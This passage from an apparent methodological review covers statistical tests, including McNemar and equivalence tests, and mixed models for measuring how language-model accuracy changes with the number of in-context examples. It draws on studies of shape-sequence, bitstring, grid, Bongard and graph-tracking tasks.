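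The figure of 0.5 is an assumption. An experiment with only one task of each kind cannot check it, because the effect of abstraction cannot be separated from the other differences between the two tasks, though software may still produce an answer. Mandujano Reyes warns that mixed models fitted to right/wrong data with weak clustering sometimes estimate the random variation as exactly zero, which turns the analysis, without notice, into one without random effects.

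### Paired tests and equivalence tests

When the same queries appear at 2 and at 16 shots, a simpler analysis is available for a single task and model. McNemar's test ignores the queries whose result stayed the same. It counts the number g that went from wrong to right and the number l that went from right to wrong, and computes

z = (g − l) / √(g + l).

If the relational task used the same 100 queries at both shot counts, its rise from 50% to 52% could mean that 26 answers turned right and 24 turned wrong, or that 3 turned right, 1 turned wrong and 96 stayed as they were. Independent guessing at each shot count would produce the first pattern, since two coin tosses disagree half the time. Neither change is significant (z is 0.3 and 1.0), but the 95% interval runs from −12 to +16 points in the first case and roughly from −2 to +6 in the second. Only the second result practically rules out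 a gain of 10 points.

Researchers can therefore learn a lot by reporting both counts. *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* reports them for 470 mathematics problems, on which a written guide distilled from demonstrations corrected about as many answers as it made wrong. The two counts differed by about 4.5 problems on average.

McNemar's test compares two conditions, with one answer per query in each. If there are repeated answers or related queries, the analyst has to group the related answers, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. Standard errors that account for this grouping can be more than three times as large as the usual ones, according to *evalci* (2026).

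To claim that extra examples make no useful difference, the experimenter needs an equivalence test. The experimenter first chooses a margin, the largest change too small to matter, say 5 points in either direction. They then test two hypotheses, that the true change is +5 points or more and that it is −5 points or less, and claim equivalence only if they reject both. This is the same as checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin. In the worked example, the relational task's 90% interval runs from −10 to +14 points, so the data don't establish either a gain or the absence of one. If there were no true change and each shot count used separate queries, the experimenter would need about 1,700 queries per shot count for an 80% chance of passing the test.

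The experimenter has to set the equivalence margin before seeing the data, as in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Otherwise, they could choose one wide enough to call the estimates equivalent. Luettgau and colleagues suggest a looser rule, under which two estimates count as equivalent if their intervals overlap completely. Having less data can make this rule easier to satisfy, because it widens the intervals, and wide intervals overlap more easily.

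### Published mixed models of accuracy

Researchers now use mixed-effects models fairly often to analyse language models, but seldom to study the number of shots. One study on a closely related subject is *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* by Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026). They described six people and their relationships, such as friend or parent, and asked questions like "Who is Amber's parent's friend?" In half of the prompts, they replaced the names and relationship words with arbitrary letters. The model had to either name the person or write the phrase as a formula, friend(parent(amber)).

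In the study's logistic mixed model, English wording had a coefficient of 0.84 relative to letters, an odds ratio of about 2.3. Writing the formula was easier for the models than naming the person (1.29), and each further relation in the phrase lowered the log-odds by 0.43. Every prompt contained one worked example, so the study cannot estimate the effect of adding more. It also does not compare an abstract task with a perceptual one, because the correct answer is the same person under either wording, and finding that person requires following the same relationships.

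The figure of 0.84 also appears to describe a single model. The reasoning model o3-mini was the reference in the regression, and when a regression has interactions, such a coefficient applies to the reference categories. On the questions that asked for a person, o3-mini scored 82.5% with letters and 91.6% in English, a gap of 0.83 in log-odds. For Qwen2.5-32B, which does not reason before answering, accuracy on the same questions went from 44% to 96%, a gap of 3.3. A single estimate of the effect of wording leaves out this difference between models. The regression's random intercept does not capture it either, because it was for the chain of relationships in each question.

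Evelo and colleagues left GPT-4.1 out of the regression because its scores were so close to perfect that the fitting procedure had trouble converging. The log-odds of a 100% score are infinite. Leaving GPT-4.1 out removed one of the models for which wording mattered most, since it scored 79% with letters and 99% in English on the questions that asked for a person. *Confronting Quasi-Separation in Logistic Mixed Effects for Linguistic Data* (2016) proposes a Bayesian analysis for data with near-perfect scores, in which mild prior assumptions about plausible effect sizes keep the estimates finite. With this method, researchers could keep an easy pattern task in the analysis after a model has mastered it.

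In the same study, human participants did better at naming the person (82.8%) than at writing the formula (71.1%). On phrases of the same length, the five models showed the opposite pattern, averaging 90% at naming the person and 96% at writing the formula. Converting the scores to another scale would not change the direction of either difference.

A regression on overall accuracy can hide a model's bias toward one answer. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models ten times whether each of 80 sentences was grammatical. Average accuracy was 59%, 56% and 57%, with no significant difference between the models. But adding an interaction between model and sentence type greatly improved the fit. Text-davinci-003 had said "yes" 89% of the time, so it was right about almost all the grammatical sentences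 and wrong about most of the others.

A foo/bar task has the same weakness. If a model answers "foo" more often as demonstrations accumulate, its accuracy will stay at 50% even though its behaviour has changed a lot. A regression can detect this shift if it includes the correct answer as a predictor and lets that predictor's effect vary with k.

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2025) tested 2023 versions of Bard, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 in a follow-up study, *Language in vivo vs. in silico*. Their regression gave each sentence a random intercept, nested within one of four grammatical phenomena. ChatGPT-4's odds of a correct answer were 5.6 times those of ChatGPT-3.5. They attribute the improvement to model size, but the three models differ in much besides size. The regression also treats the hundreds of answers from each model as the evidence, although the sample for a claim about size is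 only three models.

### Regressions on the number of shots

Some studies include demonstrations as a predictor. Chen, Wass and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge*, tested 13 models released between 2022 and 2025 on 1,886 multiple-choice questions. The odds of a correct answer were 1.17 times as high with few-shot prompts as with zero-shot prompts (95% interval 1.10 to 1.24), and average accuracy rose from 84.8% to 86.3%. Accuracy rose by about 2 points in English and in Chinese, but did not rise in Spanish. The predictor records only whether the prompt had examples, so it can't show the effect of adding more. The regression also has a random effect for the question but none for the model, which probably makes the interval too narrow for a claim about models in general.

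Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, regressed accuracy on the logarithm of the number of demonstrations for five Qwen3 language models and three models trained on DNA. The tasks were 100 hidden rules for transforming a string of eight binary digits, such as reversing it, and each prompt had from 1 to 128 demonstrations. The slope was positive and significant for every model. A baseline that always gave the most common output in the prompt did not become more accurate with more demonstrations, so the models must have been learning something about how outputs depend on inputs.

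This was a straight line fitted to accuracy, which is acceptable here because even the best model stayed below about 45%. The line hides dips in the smaller Qwen3 models' accuracy between 4 and 16 shots. Breslow and colleagues also compared simple rules with complex ones, and found that Qwen3-14B was nearly perfect when the output was constant but fell below 20% when it depended on four of the eight digits. They made that comparison only at 128 shots, so it shows that accuracy differs between the rules but not whether it rises at different rates as examples are added. Measuring those rates would require the same breakdown at every shot count.

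*Video models are in-context learners* (2026) fits a straight line to the logarithm of video-generation models' error against the logarithm of the number of shots. In one case, the error fell by 5.9% with each doubling of the number of shots. The paper tests whether the slope is zero by resampling whole groups of related results, because results within a group are not independent. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the fit starts at one shot and excludes the gain from zero to one, which may come largely from learning the answer format.

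All of these regressions assume that accuracy keeps moving in one direction. In *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025), the accuracy of Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, on arithmetic problems rose from 8.9% with no examples to 13.6% with 15, then fell to 1.4% with 127 and zero with 511. A line fitted to the results up to 15 examples rises by a little over 1 point per doubling, but a line fitted to all ten results falls by about the same amount. The longest prompts probably exceeded the length this model could process. Because adding examples always lengthens the prompt, the slope combines the effect of the examples with the effect of prompt length.

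*Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities* (2026) compares two prompts of equal length on each of 100 tasks. One contains normal demonstrations, and the other contains the same demonstrations with the outputs reassigned to the wrong inputs. Both prompts contain the same symbols, so a gap in accuracy must come from the pairing of inputs with outputs. To test the gap, the researchers take the difference in accuracy within each task and calculate how often randomly swapping the two conditions would produce an average difference at least as large.

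None of these regressions estimates b₃, the difference in slope between pattern tasks and abstract ones. *Much Ado about Prompting* shows why b₃ is hard to estimate from tasks that also differ in other ways. GPT-5.4 classified text messages on one task that the researchers considered closer to pattern recognition and two that relied more on theory. When the prompt already defined the categories, adding examples raised accuracy by 14.0 points on the first task and by 2.6 and 0.7 points on the others. But the first task had 10.5 examples per category, while the others had 3.25 and 1.25, and the researchers note that their design cannot separate the effect of task type from that of the number of examples. Without the definitions, the largest gain from examples, 37.4 points, was on one of the more theoretical tasks. Separating the two effects would require several tasks of each kind, all tested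 at the same shot counts.

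## Pattern tasks and relational tasks tested under the same conditions

TwinICL, a set of shape-sequence tests that Xue and colleagues published in September 2026, comes close to testing pattern tasks and relational tasks under the same conditions. Its 38 tasks are built from the same 12 shapes, and each model attempts every task with 2, 4, 8 and 16 demonstrations.

### Thirty-eight hidden rules

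Each task has one hidden rule that turns a row of shapes into a short written answer. In the seven selection tasks, the answer is either the shape at a certain position in a row of five or the most frequent shape in a row of 9 or 11. In the two aggregation tasks, it is the number of shapes, or of different shapes, in the row. In the nineteen transformation tasks, it is the row in an altered form, for instance reversed, rotated by two places, or with neighbouring duplicates merged. The remaining ten are relation tasks, where the answer is "foo" or "bar". In nine of these, "foo" means that two particular shapes match, and in the tenth it means that the row has an even number of shapes.

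The researchers generated 132 different rows for each task and drew demonstrations and queries from separate parts of that pool, so a query never appears among its own demonstrations. The word and image versions of a problem have the same demonstrations, in the same order, and the same correct answers, which are always text. The prompt contains no instruction. The scorer counts an answer as correct only if every shape in it is correct and in the right order.

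The main test used six open-weight models with about 4 to 35 billion weights each, three from the Qwen3.5 family and three from Gemma 4. They answered directly, with reasoning mode off.

### The averages rise

These are average accuracies, in per cent, over all 38 tasks. The last two columns show the largest and smallest Gemma models on the text version.

| Examples | Text, six models | Images, six models | Gemma 4 31B, text | Gemma 4 E4B, text |
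|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.0 | 20.1 | 37.5 | 29.3 |
| 4 | 41.6 | 26.3 | 47.9 | 36.3 |
| 8 | 48.0 | 31.5 | 57.9 | 38.9 |
| 16 | 53.3 | 33.7 | 68.3 | 40.8 |

In text, all six models improved with every doubling. Gemma 4 31B gained about 10 points each time, while Gemma 4 E4B gained 7 points, then 3, then 2. The last gain is less certain for the two smallest models. Xue and colleagues planned three random selections of demonstrations, but most of these models' results from the third exist only at 16 examples.

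Qwen3.5-35B-A3B averaged only 4.7% with two picture examples and later rose to 37.2%. Some of that improvement probably comes from learning what an answer looks like. Guessing randomly between "foo" and "bar" on the ten relation tasks, and failing all the others, would have given it 13%, so it cannot have been giving valid labels consistently with two examples.

Xue and colleagues report accuracy on individual tasks only at 16 examples, so their results show which tasks the models had mastered by then, but not how fast accuracy rose on each one. A model that scores 100% on a frequency task at 16 examples may already have scored 100% at two, in which case the task's shot curve would be as flat as the curve for a task that stayed at chance. The published figures are therefore not enough to estimate b₃, the difference in slope between pattern tasks and abstract ones.

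### Where the tasks diverge

By 16 examples, accuracy differed greatly between the tasks. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the six models, in per cent. The last column gives the score a model can get without finding the rule, by using a simpler regularity, such as the answer always being a word from the query.

| Task | Text | Images | Score without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
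| Most frequent of 9 shapes | 93–100 | 16–59 | 22 or more |
| Most frequent of 11 shapes | 89–100 | 14–61 | 18 or more |
| Third of 5 shapes | 26–93 | 11–52 | 20 |
| Number of shapes | 99–100 | 58–100 | unknown |
| Even or odd number of shapes | 46–51 | 44–55 | about 50 |
| Do two shapes match? | 98–100 | 84–93 | about 91 |
| Do the first and last of 5 match? | 86–89 | 79–89 | about 89 |
| Do the first and last of 7 match? | 77–88 | 75–88 | about 88 |
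| Do two neighbours in a row of 7 match? (six tasks) | 43–67 | 47–54 | about 50 |
| Merge neighbouring duplicates in a row of 7 | 44–99 | 4–68 | 0 |
| Reverse a row of 7 | 26–100 | 0–93 | about 0 |

Frequency tasks and neighbour tasks are the two kinds of question introduced earlier with the foo/bar prompt. In text, even the weakest model named the most frequent shape about 90% of the time. On the neighbour tasks, five of the six models averaged between 49% and 52% over the six positions.

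These averages near 50% are much stronger evidence than the 52% from 100 queries in the worked example. Each of the five averages is based on 1,800 answers, which gives a standard error of about 1.2 points if we treat the answers as independent. The true uncertainty is larger because the same demonstrations and queries recur, but a gain of 10 points over guessing would still have been clear.

Gemma 4 31B was an exception, averaging 56%. It scored 67% when the question concerned the first two shapes and 60% when it concerned the last two. With 300 answers per position, 67% is almost six standard errors above 50%. But even there, the model may not have compared the right two shapes. To make foo as common as bar, the researchers had to produce far more matching neighbours than random drawing would, and a row with a forced match tends to contain fewer different shapes. If they drew all the other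 shapes at random, answering "foo" whenever a row had five or fewer different shapes would be right about 65% of the time, wherever the pair was. The other five models did not use this clue.

### High scores for always answering "different"

Models scored 77% to 100% in text on the other same-different tasks, but a model that always answers "bar" (the label for "different") would score about 91% on two-shape rows. Xue and colleagues do not report how often each answer was correct, so we can only work out a minimum for "different" on these rows. Twelve shapes can form 144 ordered pairs, of which only 12 match. The task uses 132 distinct pairs, so at least 120 of them, or 91%, must be "different".

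All six models did better than this in text, scoring from 97.7% to 100%. Even if the weakest model made all its mistakes on matching pairs, it recognised roughly three quarters of those pairs. None of them had appeared among its demonstrations, so it could not have looked up the answers there. These models therefore learned to label a match from 16 examples, of which typically only one or two would have shown a match. As with the pigeons, though, checking for variety works just as well when there are only two items.

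When the question was about the first and last of five or seven shapes, the models showed little sign of using the relation. On five-shape rows, Qwen3.5-4B scored 88.7% both in text and with images, and two other models also scored 88.7% with images. On seven-shape rows, four scores were likewise identical, at 88.0%. Different models reading different versions of a problem would be unlikely to agree to a tenth of a point if they were comparing shapes. The two scores correspond to 266 and 264 right answers out of 300, which the models would get by always answering "different" if that answer was correct that often. Both counts are plausible because they are close to the 92% that random drawing gives. This is an inference, and confirming it would require counting the answers in the dataset.

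Gemma 4 31B had the highest text score overall but the lowest on both of these tasks, with 85.8% on five shapes and 77.2% on seven. It must have answered "foo" fairly often, and many of those answers must have been wrong. So a model that infers a wrong rule can score lower than a model that ignores the query.

A model that always answered "bar" would show the same drop from 88% on the first-and-last tasks to 50% on the neighbour tasks, so the drop does not show that neighbours are harder to compare. Such a model would also average about 62% over the ten relation tasks, while the six models averaged 62% to 65% in text and 59% to 63% with images.

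### Sameness, position and labels

The neighbour tasks require a model to locate two shapes, determine whether they match and assign the right label. Other TwinICL tasks involve only one or two of these steps.

To merge duplicates, a model has to notice when neighbouring shapes match. Every row in that task contains at least one matching pair, so copying the row unchanged is always wrong. In text, Gemma 4 31B merged the duplicates correctly in 99% of seven-shape rows, and Qwen3.5-27B in 87%. These models could evidently detect matching neighbours, yet they averaged only 56% and 50% when they had to say whether a particular pair matched. Merging is less demanding, though, because a model can copy the row and skip any shape it has just written. This is close to the "store x, seek x" procedure, which needs no symbol for "same".

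Models struggle with position even when the task involves no comparison. In text, they always or almost always succeeded when the answer was the first of five shapes. For the third and fourth shapes, all three Qwen models and Gemma 4 E4B scored between 19% and 31%, where copying one of the five words at random would give 20%. The difficulty extends beyond small open models. With reasoning off, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 always identified the most frequent of 11 shapes but identified the second of five only 27% of the time.

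The models show the same weakness on the transformation tasks. Qwen3.5-27B reversed a whole row of seven shapes without error, but when the rule was to reverse only the middle three, it succeeded 4% of the time, and no model exceeded 7%. Swapping two neighbours was easier at the ends of the row than in the middle, and Gemma 4 31B's best results on the neighbour question were also at the ends. None of these transformations depends on whether two shapes match, so same-different tasks are not the only ones the models fail with 16 examples.

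Only the relation tasks have arbitrary labels, which may themselves affect the results, as noted earlier with the foo/bar prompt. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained models on demonstrations with labels such as foo and bar because such labels give no hint about the task.

The tenth relation task suggests how much the labels might matter. All six models could count the shapes in a row, with 99% to 100% accuracy in text. When the answer was foo for an even number and bar for an odd one, they scored 46% to 51%, which is chance level, even though they could still find the answer by counting, without matching any shapes. The labels were not the only change, because the models also had to discover that odd and even mattered.

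Arbitrary labels cannot fully explain the failure, because the same labels caused little trouble with two-shape rows. No other single step explains why Gemma 4 31B failed either. In text, it found the third of five shapes 93% of the time, merged duplicates almost perfectly and labelled two-shape rows without a mistake. It could not reliably combine these steps under a rule that it had to discover, although 16 balanced examples are normally enough in principle to identify the right pair of positions. Xue and colleagues tested stated rules and reasoning on five tasks, but none involved a same-different question, so those tests cannot show whether discovering the rule was the obstacle.

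### Failures of seeing and failures of relating

The paired versions help to separate a model's difficulty with pictures from its difficulty with the rule. On the frequency tasks, Gemma 4 26B-A4B scored above 99% with text and about 30% with images. Both versions used the same examples and rule, so the pictures must have caused the drop. On the neighbour tasks, the models scored near 50% in both versions. Since they failed even when the prompt described the shapes in words, difficulty recognising pictures cannot be the main reason for their failure.

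With 16 examples, the average gap between text and images was only 2 points on the relation tasks, against 32 on the selection tasks, because on most relation tasks the models scored little better in either format than they would have by always giving the same answer. A small gap therefore doesn't mean that a model handles the pictures well, and Xue and colleagues likewise warn that it can occur when performance is poor in both formats.

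A model can recognise pictured shapes and still score much lower with pictures than with text. Qwen3.5-27B reversed seven pictured shapes correctly 93% of the time, which it could hardly have done without identifying all of them in order. But it scored 59% when the answer was the most frequent of nine pictured shapes, and about 6% on each of the four rotation tasks. It scored between 30% and 65% on the same rotations in text, so it evidently had more trouble finding or applying the rule with pictures. The frequency pictures also contained more shapes, which may explain part of the difference on that task.

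Extra examples can also help less when they are presented as images. Between 4 and 16 examples, Gemma 4 26B-A4B rose from 42.8% to 58.9% in text but only from 29.5% to 30.4% with images. From the image results alone, we might conclude that the extra examples contained nothing the model could learn from. Across all six models, the gap between text and images widened from 14 points at 2 examples to 20 at 16. An earlier paper, *VL-ICL Bench* by Zong, Bohdal and Hospedales, also found sharper and steadier gains from text examples than from examples with images.

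### When the demonstrations show only the format

A second comparison of pattern tasks with reasoning tasks seems to show the expected contrast. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on two kinds of problem, with 0, 1, 5 and 10 examples. In symbolic pattern completion, the model continues a sequence such as DYDYDY. In ambiguous reasoning, it reads a phrase that could end in two ways, such as one about depositing money at a bank, and uses a hint to choose between a financial bank and a river bank.

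Models generally scored higher on pattern completion with examples than without, though not every model improved steadily. On ambiguous reasoning, three models improved, including Mistral-7B, which rose from 80% with no examples to 91% with ten, and Qwen-14B, which rose from 66% to 76%. Several others stayed the same or got worse. Qwen-0.5B and LLaMA-3B scored 48% at every number of examples, exactly what a model would score by always choosing option A.

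Unlike the demonstrations for the other task, however, those for ambiguous reasoning showed the format of the answer but no reasoning. A flat curve on that task therefore doesn't show that the models failed to learn reasoning from examples. The test also has only 20 distinct problems, each used five times, so Qwen-14B's gain of 10 points is equivalent to about two problems.

The pattern-completion gains are also hard to interpret. The prompt states the task, and each query contains its own pattern, so a model can answer DYDYDY without any demonstrations. The demonstrations come from five different kinds of rule and, unlike those in TwinICL, do not narrow down a single hidden rule. They can show the model how to write its answer, which matters when the scorer allows only eight tokens.

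The scoring is also generous, because it ignores the order of the symbols. If the right continuation is DYD, a model that writes YDY scores 0.67 because two of the three letters overlap, and one that writes DDY gets a full score. A rising score could therefore mean that the model is using the right letters more often, without having found the alternation. Chakraborty and colleagues also took the demonstrations from the test file. Unless they removed those ten sequences from the 100 they scored, a tenth of the queries had their answers in the prompt.

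### Which bitstring rules resisted

In the bitstring study by Breslow and colleagues, every rule turns one string of eight binary digits into another, so the answer always has the same form, unlike in TwinICL. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose by an average of 2.8 points each time the number of examples doubled, from 14.0% with one example to 33.8% with 128. The largest DNA model, Evo2-40B, gained an average of 3.7 points per doubling, from 15.0% to 41.1%. Evo2 was trained only to predict the next letter in DNA sequences, so learning from examples does not seem to require training on human language.

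With few examples, some of the models' accuracy came from guessing. About a quarter of the correct outputs were all zeros or all ones, although these are only two of the 256 possible strings. The models initially produced too many of these uniform strings, which accounts for much of their accuracy with one example. As the number of examples grew, they produced fewer uniform strings and got more of the varied ones right, which is better evidence of learning than the overall average.

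Both models did well when only one of the eight input digits mattered, as in the rule "copy the last digit into every position", and both had accuracy near or below 20% when all eight mattered. On rules where four digits mattered, Qwen3-14B dropped below 20%, but Evo2-40B was still above 40% at 128 examples.

The rules that Qwen3-14B did poorly on were not especially abstract. It never succeeded at inverting every digit, which Evo2-40B did in five of eight attempts. It also failed to move each digit one place to the left and then invert it, which Evo2-40B did three times. When the rule was simply to repeat the input unchanged, Qwen3-14B succeeded once in eight attempts and Evo2-40B succeeded five times. But Qwen3-14B had three more successes than Evo2-40B on a rule that requires comparing the number of zeros with the number of ones and filling the string with the rarer digit. It had a similar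 lead on two rules that depend on whether the number of ones is odd.

Such rules have fewer possible answers than copying, though they sound more demanding. The rarer-digit rule has only two outputs, all zeros or all ones, so a model that has learned to give one of these two can be right about half the time by guessing. Copying has 256 possible outputs, and a single wrong digit makes the answer wrong. As in TwinICL, a model can score higher on the rule that seems more abstract without having learned that rule.

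The results for single rules are also very uncertain, because each comes from eight attempts. A difference as large as one success versus five would arise by chance about one time in eight, and Breslow and colleagues picked out the largest differences from 100 rules. Ambiguous examples are unlikely to have caused the failures at 128 examples. For Qwen3-4B, the researchers counted the wrong answers that would have been right under another of the 100 rules that also fitted all the examples. Such answers made up 16% of cases with one example and less than 1% with eight, and there were none with 32.

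The layout of the prompt is a more likely cause. Breslow and colleagues replaced 0 and 1 with two random digits, left out the arrow between input and output, and used a third random digit in place of a line break. If 3 stands for one, 1 for zero and 6 for the line break, a demonstration of copying the shorter string 1010 becomes 313131316. To learn even this rule, the model has to work out where the input ends and the output begins. When they put the arrows and line breaks back, the Qwen3 models learned to copy without difficulty.

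## Rule-finding puzzles: grids, pictures, graphs and formal languages

Judging whether two neighbouring shapes match is a narrow task, so a model that stays at chance on it after 16 examples may still learn other abstract rules. Researchers have also measured how accuracy changes with the number of examples on puzzles where the solver has to find a hidden rule and apply it to a new case. On most kinds of puzzle they have tried, accuracy rises for at least some models, but the gains are very uneven and come partly from shortcuts.

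### Grid puzzles

The best-known puzzles of this sort belong to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to produce the output grid for one more input. Language models usually receive the grids as numbers, with one number per colour. This is a small one:

```
0 0 5       3 3 3
0 5 0   →   4 4 4
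5 0 0       2 2 2

0 0 5       3 3 3
0 0 5   →   3 3 3
0 0 5       3 3 3

0 0 5
5 0 0   →   ?
0 5 0
```

Each row is filled according to the position of its 5, with 3s if the 5 is on the right, 4s if it is in the middle and 2s if it is on the left. The answer is therefore a row of 3s, a row of 2s and a row of 4s. The first pair alone would also fit a simpler rule, "always fill the top row with 3s, the middle row with 4s and the bottom row with 2s", but the second pair rules it out. Even a perfect solver would do better with two pairs than with one, so when accuracy on such puzzles rises with more examples, it is partly because the extra examples make the puzzles solvable.

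*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of example pairs from one to four. The puzzles came from ARC-TGI, a collection of programs that can each generate unlimited puzzles from one ARC rule by changing the colours, positions and grid sizes. Three small open-weight models attempted about 5,800 puzzles from 186 of these programs, and the puzzles stayed the same as the number of examples changed. An answer counted as correct only if every cell was right. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

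| Examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen1.5-MoE | T5Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.7 | 20.1 | 43.6 |
| 2 | 45.8 | 26.5 | 37.9 |
| 3 | 49.5 | 28.3 | 27.0 |
| 4 | 51.9 | 30.6 | 23.4 |

Increasing the number of examples from one to four raised accuracy by 15 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 10 points for Qwen1.5-MoE, but lowered it by 20 points for T5Gemma, which went from the most accurate of the three models to the least.

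The extra examples must have contained useful information, since the two Qwen models improved with them on the same puzzles. T5Gemma probably struggled with the longer prompt. It accepts about 8,000 tokens, while Qwen3-1.7B accepts about 32,000, and it performs poorly on large inputs in general. After training only on small grids, T5Gemma solved 64% of small puzzles but 6% of large ones that followed the same rules, while Qwen3-1.7B solved 69% and 24%. Nishat and colleagues caution that the models also differ in architecture and original training, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

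The researchers had already trained all three models on other puzzles from the same programs, so a model could use the examples to work out which familiar rule applied. Qwen3-1.7B reached 54% on new puzzles from those programs but never more than 3.5% on the original ARC evaluation puzzles. Its rising curve is therefore weak evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar rule from examples.

The DRE-Bench benchmark sorts grid puzzles into four levels. Level 1 rules concern a visible attribute, such as the size, number or shape of the objects. Level 2 rules move, rotate or mirror objects, Level 3 rules involve sorting, categories or planning, and Level 4 rules imitate physics, such as gravity. In *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the number of examples given to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model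 from January 2025. With more examples, its accuracy improved noticeably at Levels 2, 3 and 4 but little at Level 1.

We would expect the reverse if abstraction itself prevented models from learning from examples, because Level 1 is the closest of the four levels to a perceptual pattern task. Yang and colleagues suggest that extra examples do little when a model has already mastered a task or cannot do it at all. But R1 had not mastered Level 1 in their main test. It averaged 58% on that level, including 69% on counting and 8% on shape, and did slightly better on Level 2 (63%).

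The Level 1 puzzles in the test that varied the number of examples may have been easy. In a companion experiment on whether pictures help, GPT-4o scored 88% at Level 1 with text alone, compared with 51% in the main test, so the researchers seem to have chosen easier puzzles for that experiment. If R1 received the same puzzles, it had little room to improve. The gain at Level 4 also needs caution, because R1 averaged 0.5% there in the main test and could improve visibly while still failing nearly every puzzle.

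### Pictures sorted by a hidden rule

A Bongard problem, a format Mikhail Bongard introduced in 1970, has six pictures on the left and six on the right. The pictures on each side share a property that those on the other side lack. In one problem, the arrows in each left-hand picture point in different directions, while those in each right-hand picture point the same way. This is a visual same-different rule, and each picture works as a demonstration whose output is "left" or "right".

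In *Bongard-RWR+*, Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025) used realistic AI-generated images to turn 54 such problems into 5,400 variants. They tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text, in several ways. In one test, the model chose the rule from a list of 16, where guessing would give 6%. In another, it assigned a new image to the left or right side, where guessing would give 50%. A third test repeated the second with written descriptions in place of all the images. The table shows accuracy in per cent on a version of the problems with two to six images a side.

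| Images a side | InternVL2.5, choosing the rule | LLaVA-Next, choosing the rule | InternVL2.5, placing an image | InternVL2.5, placing a description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46 | 18 | 51 | 56 |
| 3 | 54 | 19 | 54 | 60 |
| 4 | 46 | 19 | 54 | 61 |
| 5 | 58 | 19 | 54 | 62 |
| 6 | 62 | 20 | 55 | 67 |

InternVL2.5 gained 16 points at choosing the rule, while LLaVA-Next, the larger model, gained almost nothing. InternVL2.5's accuracy fell back to its starting point at four images. This dip may come from the particular images used, because the researchers picked the most varied set separately for each count instead of adding images to the previous set. InternVL2.5 also did better on problems with more varied images. When the researchers divided the problems into three groups by how much the images on a side differed from one another, it chose the right rule 50% of the time in the least varied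 group and 62% in the most varied. That 12-point gap is not much smaller than the gain from tripling the number of images.

InternVL2.5 gained 16, 4 or 11 points on the same rules, depending on the task. Part of the difference comes from the tasks' different chance levels. If we assume, as in the earlier guessing correction, that a model either knows the answer or guesses, InternVL2.5 went from knowing 42% of the rules to knowing 59%. On the descriptions it went from 12% to 34%, a larger gain, and on the images from 2% to 10%.

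The small gain in placing images may not come from learning the rule. Pawlonka and colleagues also ran a simple program that compares the new image with those on each side and picks the side it resembles more. The program has no access to the rule, yet its accuracy rose from 54% with two images a side to 59% with six, and it beat every vision-language model at every number of images. A model that relied on general resemblance could therefore also improve slightly with more examples.

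Choosing the rule from a list is also easier than it sounds, because the wrong options come from other problems and a model can often discard them on a rough impression of the pictures. On the main version of the dataset, InternVL2.5 chose the right rule out of 16 in 57% of problems but placed a new image correctly only 50% of the time, the same as guessing. It could often recognise a description of the rule but not apply it to a new image.

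Descriptions helped other models as well. DeepSeek-R1, which cannot see images, rose from 56% to 70% when it used descriptions written by InternVL2.5. Some of the difficulty therefore lies in extracting the relevant details from pictures, as it did on TwinICL's pictured frequency tasks. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025.

### Finding the way on an unseen map

Graph tracking gives the clearest evidence that examples can help a model with an abstract relation. The following problem is a reduced version of it:

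```
Walk: apple, pear, plum, fig, kiwi, mango, plum, date, grape, date, lime, pear, apple
apple → lime
fig → date
kiwi →
```

The fruits stand on a map that the model never sees, and the walk moves from each fruit to one of its neighbours. The walk is enough to reconstruct the map, apart from which way round it lies:

```
apple   pear    lime
fig     plum    date
kiwi    mango   grape
```

In both solved pairs, the answer lies two steps to the right, so kiwi goes with grape. Copying from the walk does not work, because grape never appears two places before or after kiwi.

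Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, used larger maps, mostly of 16 places, with walks of 48 to 80 fruits. They built on *Language models struggle to use representations learned in-context* (Lepori and colleagues, 2026), which found that both open and closed models fail at this kind of task. They placed between 1 and 32 solved problems before the query. Each solved problem had its own walk, pairs and arrangement of fruits, so the relation carried over from one problem to the next, but specific pairs such as "kiwi goes with grape" did not.

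Accuracy rose with the number of solved problems in the prompt, then gradually levelled off, for all three Qwen3 models the researchers tested first and on all five map layouts. Llama, Gemma and Ministral models behaved similarly. GPT-6.1-Terra, a closed model from 2026, passed 80% accuracy with 32 solved problems. It could not have written out intermediate steps, because the researchers had turned its reasoning off, asked for a single fruit with no explanation and limited the reply to 16 tokens.

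Some of this improvement comes from a shortcut. On a map of 16 places, the six solved pairs and the query mention 13 different fruits, and the answer is always one of the other three. A model that learns this from the solved problems can raise its accuracy from 6% to 33% by guessing among those three, without using the map. The effective chance level therefore rises with the number of examples, as it does when a model learns to copy a word from a TwinICL query.

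To measure the shortcut, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the walk in the query, which kept the same fruits but removed the information about neighbours. The small Qwen3 models did almost as well with the shuffled walk, so most of their gain must have come from elimination. Qwen3.7-Plus, GPT-6.1-Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which are all closed models, did clearly better with the real walk. When a model picked one of the three remaining fruits, it was right more than a third of the time, and for the closed models this share grew substantially with more solved problems.

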